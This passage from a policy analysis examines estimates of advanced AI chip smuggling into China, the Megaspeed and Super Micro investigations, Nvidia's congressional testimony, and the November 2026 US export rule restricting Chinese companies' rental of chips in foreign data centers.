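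The strength of these objections depends on what the data centers do. If a campus in Abu Dhabi mostly answers questions from users in India and East Africa, its American operators can send the work elsewhere after an attack, though service would be slower. A cluster that trains a leading model is harder to replace, and the weights stored there would be worth stealing. The 2025 framework reserved capacity for approved companies without publicly limiting what they could train. BIS's July 2026 rule also has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's limits on training the most powerful closed models abroad.

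## Smuggling and resale to China

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025, though the number is very uncertain. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations, so one newer chip can count as two or more. The median is about 13 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap on ordinary licenses for a country, and about five times G42's first large license.

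When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued for worldwide limits in January 2025, it assumed that chips would be diverted to China but did not say how many. Later estimates rely on indictments, journalists' interviews with dealers, and guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. They count only chips that physically enter China, not those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

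### From an order to a Chinese data center

A smuggler first needs a buyer that the seller will accept. This can be a shell company or a real business that falsely claims it will use the chips itself. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* describes an alleged scheme that used a Florida real estate company as a front. In a much larger case involving Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, prosecutors say an intermediary ordered more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them to China.

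The chips often travel through a third country. In 2024 and 2025, exporters could send them to Malaysia or Singapore without a license unless they knew that the chips would go on to China or that the buyer was headquartered there. The importer could then sell the chips to a broker, who would ship them again with new paperwork. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers, so it may know the first owner but none of the later ones.

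Selling the chips in China is legal there, so dealers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarizes a Financial Times investigation that found ready-built racks on sale, along with Nvidia's B200 chip, from its newer Blackwell generation.

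CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, because smugglers combine tactics. A single shipment can use a front company to hide the user, a stop in Malaysia to hide the destination and a false invoice to hide the contents. An official who checks only one of these may find nothing wrong.

Smuggled chips are expensive for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI estimates black-market prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. At those prices, a Chinese company with $1 billion to spend gets between half and two-thirds of the chips an American company could buy for the same money. So the controls can slow Chinese developers by raising their costs, even when many chips get through.

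### How the estimates work

In 2023 chip smuggling seemed to be small in scale. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand (CNAS, 2023). They expected the trade to grow as AI became more important to the Chinese state and its companies.

The think tank's next study, CNAS (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The study also reviewed online listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called these data patchy and probably unreliable. A dealer can advertise chips it doesn't have, and several dealers can offer the same ones.

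Their model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI adopted this approach, using ranges of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. Values near the middle of those ranges, such as 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists could find, and that end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000. But the evidence doesn't rule out that the typical dealer sold 400 chips a year, which would lower the total to about 37,000.

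Epoch AI made a second estimate from the export side. It added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never reached China, and increased it to account for undetected cases.

The estimate depends most on how much of the trade authorities and journalists detect, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. If three-quarters of the servers in the Super Micro case reached China, along with half of the chips apparently missing from the company Megaspeed, the total including smaller cases is about 191,000 H100 equivalents. If 80 percent of this reporting is accurate, about 153,000 remain. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of the trade is detected, and dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives about 610,000. A detection rate of 10 percent gives 1.5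 million, and a rate of 80 percent gives 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar range for this method, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, for which there is no direct evidence. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the rates at which authorities detect tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It reasoned that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes that person's earlier shipments. That is plausible, but a smuggler who uses a new front company for every order may be much harder to trace than a tax evader.

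Epoch AI combined the two methods, giving more weight to the alleged cases. The table compares its results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which extended the CNAS estimate into 2025. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
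| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| ChinaTalk, including CNAS for 2024 | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The three sources agree fairly well on the number of chips but less well on computing power, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers carried newer chips. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS model for half of its estimate. A mistake about Chinese dealers would therefore affect all three.

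Customs records offer a more independent check. A September 2026 data insight in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian records of servers shipped from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Exporters in Malaysia may want to hide where the servers are going, but importers in China have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

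Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, because Malaysia may record servers that travel through Hong Kong as exports to Hong Kong, and some of the machines may contain no controlled chips. Still, the records suggest that this one route could have carried a large share of Epoch AI's median estimate.

The Financial Times found that dealers sold $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100 equivalents. A full year at that pace would total 176,000, well below Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, but the newspaper could count only the sales it had found.

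### Compared with legal supply

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the country's AI computing power on the median estimate, about a fifth on the lowest and more than half on the highest. The median estimate is only about 3 percent of AI computing power worldwide, roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

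Buyers took the risk because smuggled servers gave them more computing power for their money than the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. Before the April 2025 restriction, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, or about 12,000 H100s per billion dollars. The servers in the Super Micro case provided the equivalent of about 56,000 per billion. Even at twice the normal price, a smuggled server gave more than twice as much computing power per dollar as the H20. This comparison applies mainly to training, because the H20's fast memory makes it better at running finished models than these figures suggest.

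Chinese factories could not fill the gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's AI chip production at 1 to 4 percent of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, counting chips built with smuggled high-bandwidth memory. Because Chinese factories can't make enough chips, each smuggled shipment adds a good deal to what Chinese developers can do.

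Legal sales might also reduce smuggling, as supporters of selling to China would expect. Black-market demand appeared to fall when Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. China then limited H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market recovered.

### Charges and guilty pleas

The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026. According to the statement, the alleged trade was worth billions of dollars. Most of that value comes from charges that prosecutors still have to prove.

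The clearest proof of smuggling comes from Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. According to Epoch AI's database, about 1,776 H100s covered by the plea deal probably reached China. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen.

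The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the smaller Florida case, in which prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Prosecutors allege that the group sent China about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, between October 2024 and January 2025, and received more than $3.8 million in wire transfers. Authorities stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

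In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using a company in El Monte, California, to export chips worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025). Like the alleged Florida scheme and the Houston one, this case involved a US company. A cap on exports to Malaysia or India would not stop a smuggler who buys chips in Texas and mislabels the shipment, though worldwide limits work better against schemes that first gather chips in a third country.

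In by far the largest case, brought in 2026, prosecutors accuse several people connected with Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that passed them on to China. The indictment says that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and alleges that most of the servers the intermediary ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

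The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's database, and Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000. Together they make up nearly 90 percent of the total, while the Houston plea covers less than 1 percent. If prosecutors fail to prove the Super Micro charges and Megaspeed's missing chips are found in Malaysia, the known cases will amount to a much smaller trade.

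### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found machines equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The difference of about 50,000 is the basis for the suspicion that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

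The missing chips could also have been in a warehouse, on a ship or at a site that Nvidia didn't count, and Megaspeed could have resold some of them legally. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to the Justice Department. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

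Nvidia may have known earlier of the government's interest in Megaspeed. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities first asked for Megaspeed records in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

Sources also conflict on when Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed ended. The joint statement and Nvidia both give June 2025. But Teter said that he directed the company to block sales in October, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Megaspeed had been importing an average of about $150 million of Nvidia hardware a month, so four extra months of sales could have been worth about $600 million. The two dates may refer to different steps, and shipping records could show when sales ended.

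Teter said that Nvidia had blocked companies in Alice Huang's wider network since November, but that it might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. Server makers that didn't know about the block could have kept selling to those companies, however promptly Nvidia acted.

The handling of the investigation is also disputed. The New York Times reported that Teter contacted Commerce investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Stanciuc (2026) covered the report under the headline *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, which implies that the lawyer's intervention caused the halt. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the account comes from unnamed officials and that Commerce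 says it acted "strictly by the book".

Teter confirmed part of the story to the House committee. He said he raised the matter with Kessler, who directed him to enforcement officials, and that those officials told him sharing information about an open investigation would be highly unusual. His account shows that Nvidia tried to learn about the investigation, but not that anyone stopped the investigation. The Justice Department's request to take over the case could explain why Commerce stepped back.

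The first public charges connected with Megaspeed came on December 8, 2026, when prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment. Prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*. Chastain (2026) reported in *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed* that prosecutors accuse Shao and two other defendants of diverting servers for Megaspeed and its customers. All three defendants are individuals, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

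The indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI's database counts some machines twice. In April, Epoch added the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases together because it thought Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Super Micro case were different companies with different suppliers.

In mid-November, Megaspeed said that the earlier reports were not supported by verifiable evidence and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). It also said that Alice Huang had left the company at the end of August 2025.

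### Huang's resignation and the questions from Congress

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

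Teter described a 2025 meeting in which Jensen Huang, other Nvidia executives, Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed an investigation of her in Singapore. When lawmakers asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to contact the US government as a favor to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". Jensen Huang denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy.

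Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, a day after President Trump publicly called for his return. Trump said his attorney general knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The investigations continued. *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a review by Nvidia's independent directors, and a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation into whether Nvidia misled investors.

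Members of Congress from both parties want to know what the government told Nvidia. BIS can notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia says it never got such a letter about Megaspeed and that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce for a list of all such letters since January 2025. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not shared its concerns with the company.

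The lack of a letter helps Nvidia but is not a complete defense. The export regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a company can break the law without a formal warning if it has learned enough from other sources. A request for sales records shows that investigators are interested in a customer, but not what they have found. The investigators may also have kept quiet to avoid alerting Megaspeed.

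Senators also asked why the government had let the sales continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. The Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Nvidia's denials

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Public evidence already contradicted him, though nobody had proved how large the trade was. American newspapers had interviewed dozens of dealers in 2024, and according to Teter, the government had asked Nvidia about Megaspeed before the end of that year.

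On December 1, 2026, lawmakers from two House committees questioned Huang for about 11 hours. He said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier statement. Two days later, under oath in the Senate, he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

Huang's position on Megaspeed also shifted that week. In his prepared statement for the House, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was doing so, and that he had seen reports raising further questions. He added that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That last claim could be true even if all 50,000 missing processors are in China, because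 it concerns what Nvidia believed when it made the sales.

Nvidia's beliefs about smuggling depended on how closely it checked for missing chips. Teter told the House committee that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. One of the shipments that authorities stopped in the Florida case contained 50 chips. A company that overlooks losses of that size could miss a lot of smuggling by small front companies, although it should still notice 50,000 missing chips.

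Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls. It has also introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that it says can help detect smuggling. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. He is probably right, but Nvidia and the server makers have sales and service records that no outside researcher can see.

### Data that would narrow the range

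An independent count of Megaspeed's processors would be the quickest way to reduce the uncertainty. Investigators could match the serial numbers of the 136,000 chips against machines in its data centers, then trace any missing chips through warehouse and resale records. Up to 111,000 H100 equivalents that are now only suspected cases would be either confirmed or removed from the database.

To estimate the detection rate, BIS would need to inspect shipments at random as well as those that look suspicious. Suppose it picked 200 past shipments to Southeast Asia and couldn't find the chips from ten of them. It could then conclude with 95 percent confidence that chips had gone missing from roughly 3 to 9 percent of all such shipments. The top of that range is three times the bottom, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's range. Inspectors would still have to find out where the missing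 chips went and weight large shipments more heavily.

Better shipping records would make such audits cheaper. CSIS proposes that the government certify chip distributors, require them to use approved logistics companies, and replace paper waybills with digital ones that are harder to forge. A smuggler could still unpack a server after delivery, so these records would be better evidence of how the chips were shipped than of what happened to them afterward.

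In China, researchers could make test purchases or ask dealers for photographs of serial numbers. The serial numbers would let them avoid double counting a machine offered by several dealers. Nvidia could also match the numbers to its sales records to identify each chip's first buyer. This evidence would be most useful to the dealer model for 2025, because journalists published fewer counts of dealers that year than in 2024, even though Epoch AI estimates that the trade grew.

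## Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model on restricted American chips without smuggling them, by renting a cluster in a foreign data center and operating it over the internet. US export controls generally allowed this until November 2026.

### Why controls on shipments leave rentals open

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou rents 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Its engineers upload their training data, run the job remotely and then download the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The developer can then run the model on whatever chips it has in China, while the H100s stay in Johor and still belong to the Malaysian company.

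The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and renting computing power through the cloud involves none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power this way was not subject to the regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed companies to let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download it or otherwise receive controlled code or technology.

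BIS took this position more than a decade before it first restricted AI chips, and didn't change it then. It has sometimes limited remote access by attaching conditions to licenses. For example, the January 2026 rule on sales to China requires chip recipients to screen their customers and keep out unauthorized remote users. But a license condition binds only companies that need a license, and before November a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor generally didn't need one.

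### How much they rent

Public figures on these rentals are poor. BIS did not say how much computing was involved when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

The best-documented supplier is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that prosecutors have linked to smuggling. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's sites and found machines equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The chips were where they were supposed to be, so they don't count as smuggled, but Chinese customers may have been using most of them.

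Epoch AI counts the roughly 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed as 111,000 H100 equivalents. If the processors Nvidia found were as powerful on average, they would equal about 190,000 H100s, which is more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The 190,000 figure is an upper limit for Chinese use of the processors Nvidia found, since Megaspeed may have had other customers.

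Estimates for the whole region are much weaker. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) cites a Shanghai-based former manager of a data center project in Malaysia, who said operators may have reserved half of their contracted electricity for Chinese clients. The source also said that contracts exaggerate real demand because operators may lock in a price for more power than they need, since the profit can exceed the penalty for leaving the power unused.

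Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, counted 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. At the ratio of power to chips in the Saudi company Humain's plans, that would run about 7.6 million processors, or 15 times the largest annual chip imports reported for the United Arab Emirates. Much of this capacity must be unbuilt or intended for other kinds of computing, so counting half of it as Chinese AI use would greatly overstate that use.

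### The guidance of May 2026

Chinese companies rented chips partly because the rules restricted them from buying them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that the 2023 license requirement for buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent still applied everywhere outside the United States. Exporters could still use any available license exception.

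Exporters therefore cannot rely only on a Malaysian or Emirati delivery address. Mondaq (2026) advises them to identify the buyer's parent company and headquarters before shipping, and to check recent sales, distributors and new customers for Chinese owners they may have missed.

The guidance covered who receives the chips and didn't restrict renting them. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor could buy 2,000 H100s only if the supplier had a license, but it could rent the same number from a Malaysian company nearby.

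### A license that depends on the customer

BIS released the November 2026 rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but it now also asks whom the data center will serve. The rule does not declare cloud computing to be an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access without entirely reversing it.

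As Morrison Foerster explains, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement applies worldwide. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is the regulatory measure of a chip's computing power.

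An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them fall just under the threshold of 12,000,000 and 758 exceed it. The newer GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so about 200 of them reach the threshold. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72. A data center can therefore use two full racks for Chinese customers without crossing the threshold, but not three.

The limit applies to the data center as a whole. If eight Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same operator, together they exceed it. But one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without putting any operator over the limit. Chips split up this way would be poorly suited to training a single large model, because training requires them to exchange results constantly, but they would work well for answering users' questions with a finished model.

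TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't reflect how long a customer keeps the chips. A developer can rent 700 H100s for a year, a total of 8,400 chip-months, without crossing it, while one that rents 1,000 for a month crosses it with only 1,000 chip-months.

### Linked sites and later changes of use

BIS counts "linked" data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the requirement by dividing a cluster among several buildings. Data centers are linked if a network connects them so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a company rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites in Johor. Each site provides a TPP of about 4.7 million, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their combined TPP is about 14.2 million.

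Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest of their networks. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of public comment. A company with dozens of sites may find it hard to tell which count as linked, since ordinary cloud services copy data between buildings.

The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. Suppose a Norwegian company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers, doesn't find enough of those customers, and a year later agrees to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese developer. The company needs a license to do this, even if it had no part in the original export from the United States. Without this provision, an operator could order chips for local customers and then rent them to Chinese developers after delivery.

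Under the "de minimis" provisions of the EAR, some foreign-made products fall outside the regulations if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. BIS has removed this exclusion for chips headed to a data center covered by the new rule, so a foreign company also cannot avoid the controls by building the chips into another product.

### Existing services and recommender systems

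Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", according to the rule. A separate 30-day allowance covers certain shipments that were already on their way.

BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. The deadline for existing services is about four weeks later, so operators may have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold. Their applications should give the government a better count of large rentals than it has published so far.

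The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, products or advertisements to show someone. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions online shops and social media companies as the beneficiaries. For example, a Chinese shopping company could rent thousands of chips in Singapore to rank products for its customers in Southeast Asia.

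The company may use the exempted capacity for nothing else, and the exception comes with reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). How the company uses the chips is harder to check than the customer's name. The same H100 can switch between ranking products and training a chatbot, and a cloud operator doesn't normally inspect its customers' programs. An operator could look at how the chips exchange data or when they are busy, but modern recommenders are also large AI models that need training, so the pattern may not be conclusive.

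### Five more countries

The rule's second main provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers.

The BIS license requirement excludes buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The exporter has to report these transactions, monthly according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Johor without waiting for a license, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply for one.

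That exclusion doesn't apply to the separate requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies. The table combines the two new requirements with the older one for Chinese-owned buyers. It covers only cases where the Chinese customers want the chips for something other than recommender systems.

| Buyer of advanced chips | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
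| American company in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report |
| American company in Malaysia, renting 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies | Yes, because of the customers |
| Polish company in Poland, no Chinese customers | No |
| Polish company in Poland, renting 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies | Yes, because of the customers |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Poland | Yes, because of the owner |

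The Polish company with no Chinese customers needs no license because BIS has formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement, several of its license exceptions and its control on model weights. The requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 have returned to their earlier form.

BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were restricted data center chips unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The rule also gives manufacturers and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption for some chip designers, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. Without this change, a designer might order powerful chips directly from a foreign factory and describe them as something harmless.

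### Who wrote the rule

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text, it said that officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff, had directed the work and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The statement came during a public dispute within the cabinet. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension on the day of the release and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, according to ABC News. Trump left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Chinese leader Xi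 Jinping.

BIS officials have to answer exporters' questions, decide on licenses and investigate violations under a rule that two other parts of the government wrote. If they interpret "linked" or "significant" more generously than the Treasury intended, companies may get conflicting signals.

### The case for restricting rentals

Supporters argue that controls on shipments make little sense if a company can use the same chips remotely. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. BIS says in the rule that it wants to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

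This argument is strongest for training. The Hangzhou developer in the earlier example leaves Johor with a finished model that it can copy and use indefinitely, including for the military purposes that worried BIS in 2022. Renting is also easier than smuggling in some respects, because the developer doesn't have to pay black-market prices or find someone to repair smuggled machines.

The argument is weaker for running finished models. A Chinese company that uses rented chips to answer customers' questions has to keep renting, so the operator can cut it off at any time. The threshold does not distinguish between the two uses, although it exempts small rentals.

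Renting also has two advantages over smuggling for the United States: the operator knows at least the name on the contract, and inspectors can visit the chips. The American government loses both if the rule leads a Chinese developer to use a smuggler instead. A license requirement suits this problem better than a ban because BIS can approve a rental on condition that the operator keeps logs or limits what the customer trains. Whether BIS will approve many such rentals should become clearer after February.

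### What an exporter can know

The new requirement depends on "knowledge", which under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS also expects exporters and the operators of data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

Nvidia might sell a chip to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells it to a data center company in Thailand. The Thai company rents it to a cloud service in Singapore, which rents it by the hour to a software company whose parent is in Shenzhen. Nvidia may know the server maker and the Thai company, but only the Singapore service deals with the final user, and that user has a reason to hide its parent. The exporter also has to predict who will use the chips, because the data center may not sign its customers until after the chips arrive.

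The provision on later changes of use deals with this by placing the duty on whoever has the chips at the time, which is sensible because the operator knows its customers best. But a Thai operator may have no employees or property in the United States, so American authorities would struggle to fine it. Their main penalty is to refuse it more chips, which works well against a growing cloud company but not against a front company that planned to make only one purchase.

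Washington can also put pressure on governments. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. According to Stan, the possible penalties include import restrictions and new license requirements. Such penalties would give host governments a reason to check on operators, but they could also punish honest companies for violations by others in the same country.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but to find out who is using them, the inspector has to read contracts, ownership records and usage logs.

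### Earlier deployments

BIS also takes a position in the rule on whether data centers that served Chinese companies before November were legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable".

Operators have a good argument that they did nothing wrong by renting out their chips. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside the regulations, and companies invested on that basis. The 90-day provision also fits poorly with the rest of export law, because a license normally authorizes a shipment or transfer that hasn't happened yet, and these chips are already in place. The stated consequence for an operator that doesn't get a license is difficulty with future shipments, which is easier to defend in court than a fine for past rentals.

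The operators' position is weaker where a Chinese company was more than an ordinary customer. If the company financed the chips, chose them and controlled the building, investigators could argue that it had really bought them through a local partner, and a purchase has needed a license since 2023. The May guidance protected only "bona fide" operators whose other activities complied with the regulations. Contracts and payment records would often show whether the Chinese company was an ordinary customer or the real buyer.

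### The choice of countries

The evidence for including Malaysia and Singapore is fairly strong. Megaspeed had its headquarters in Singapore and data centers in Malaysia, and customs records suggest large unreported shipments of servers from Malaysia to China. On November 24, 2026, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, which gives some support for including Thailand.

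None of this explains why Brazil is on the list. BIS may have evidence that it can't publish, or it may expect dealers to move there as controls tighten in Asia. If BIS published even a rough comparison of diversion risks, governments on the list could see what they need to fix, and others could judge whether BIS had treated those governments fairly.

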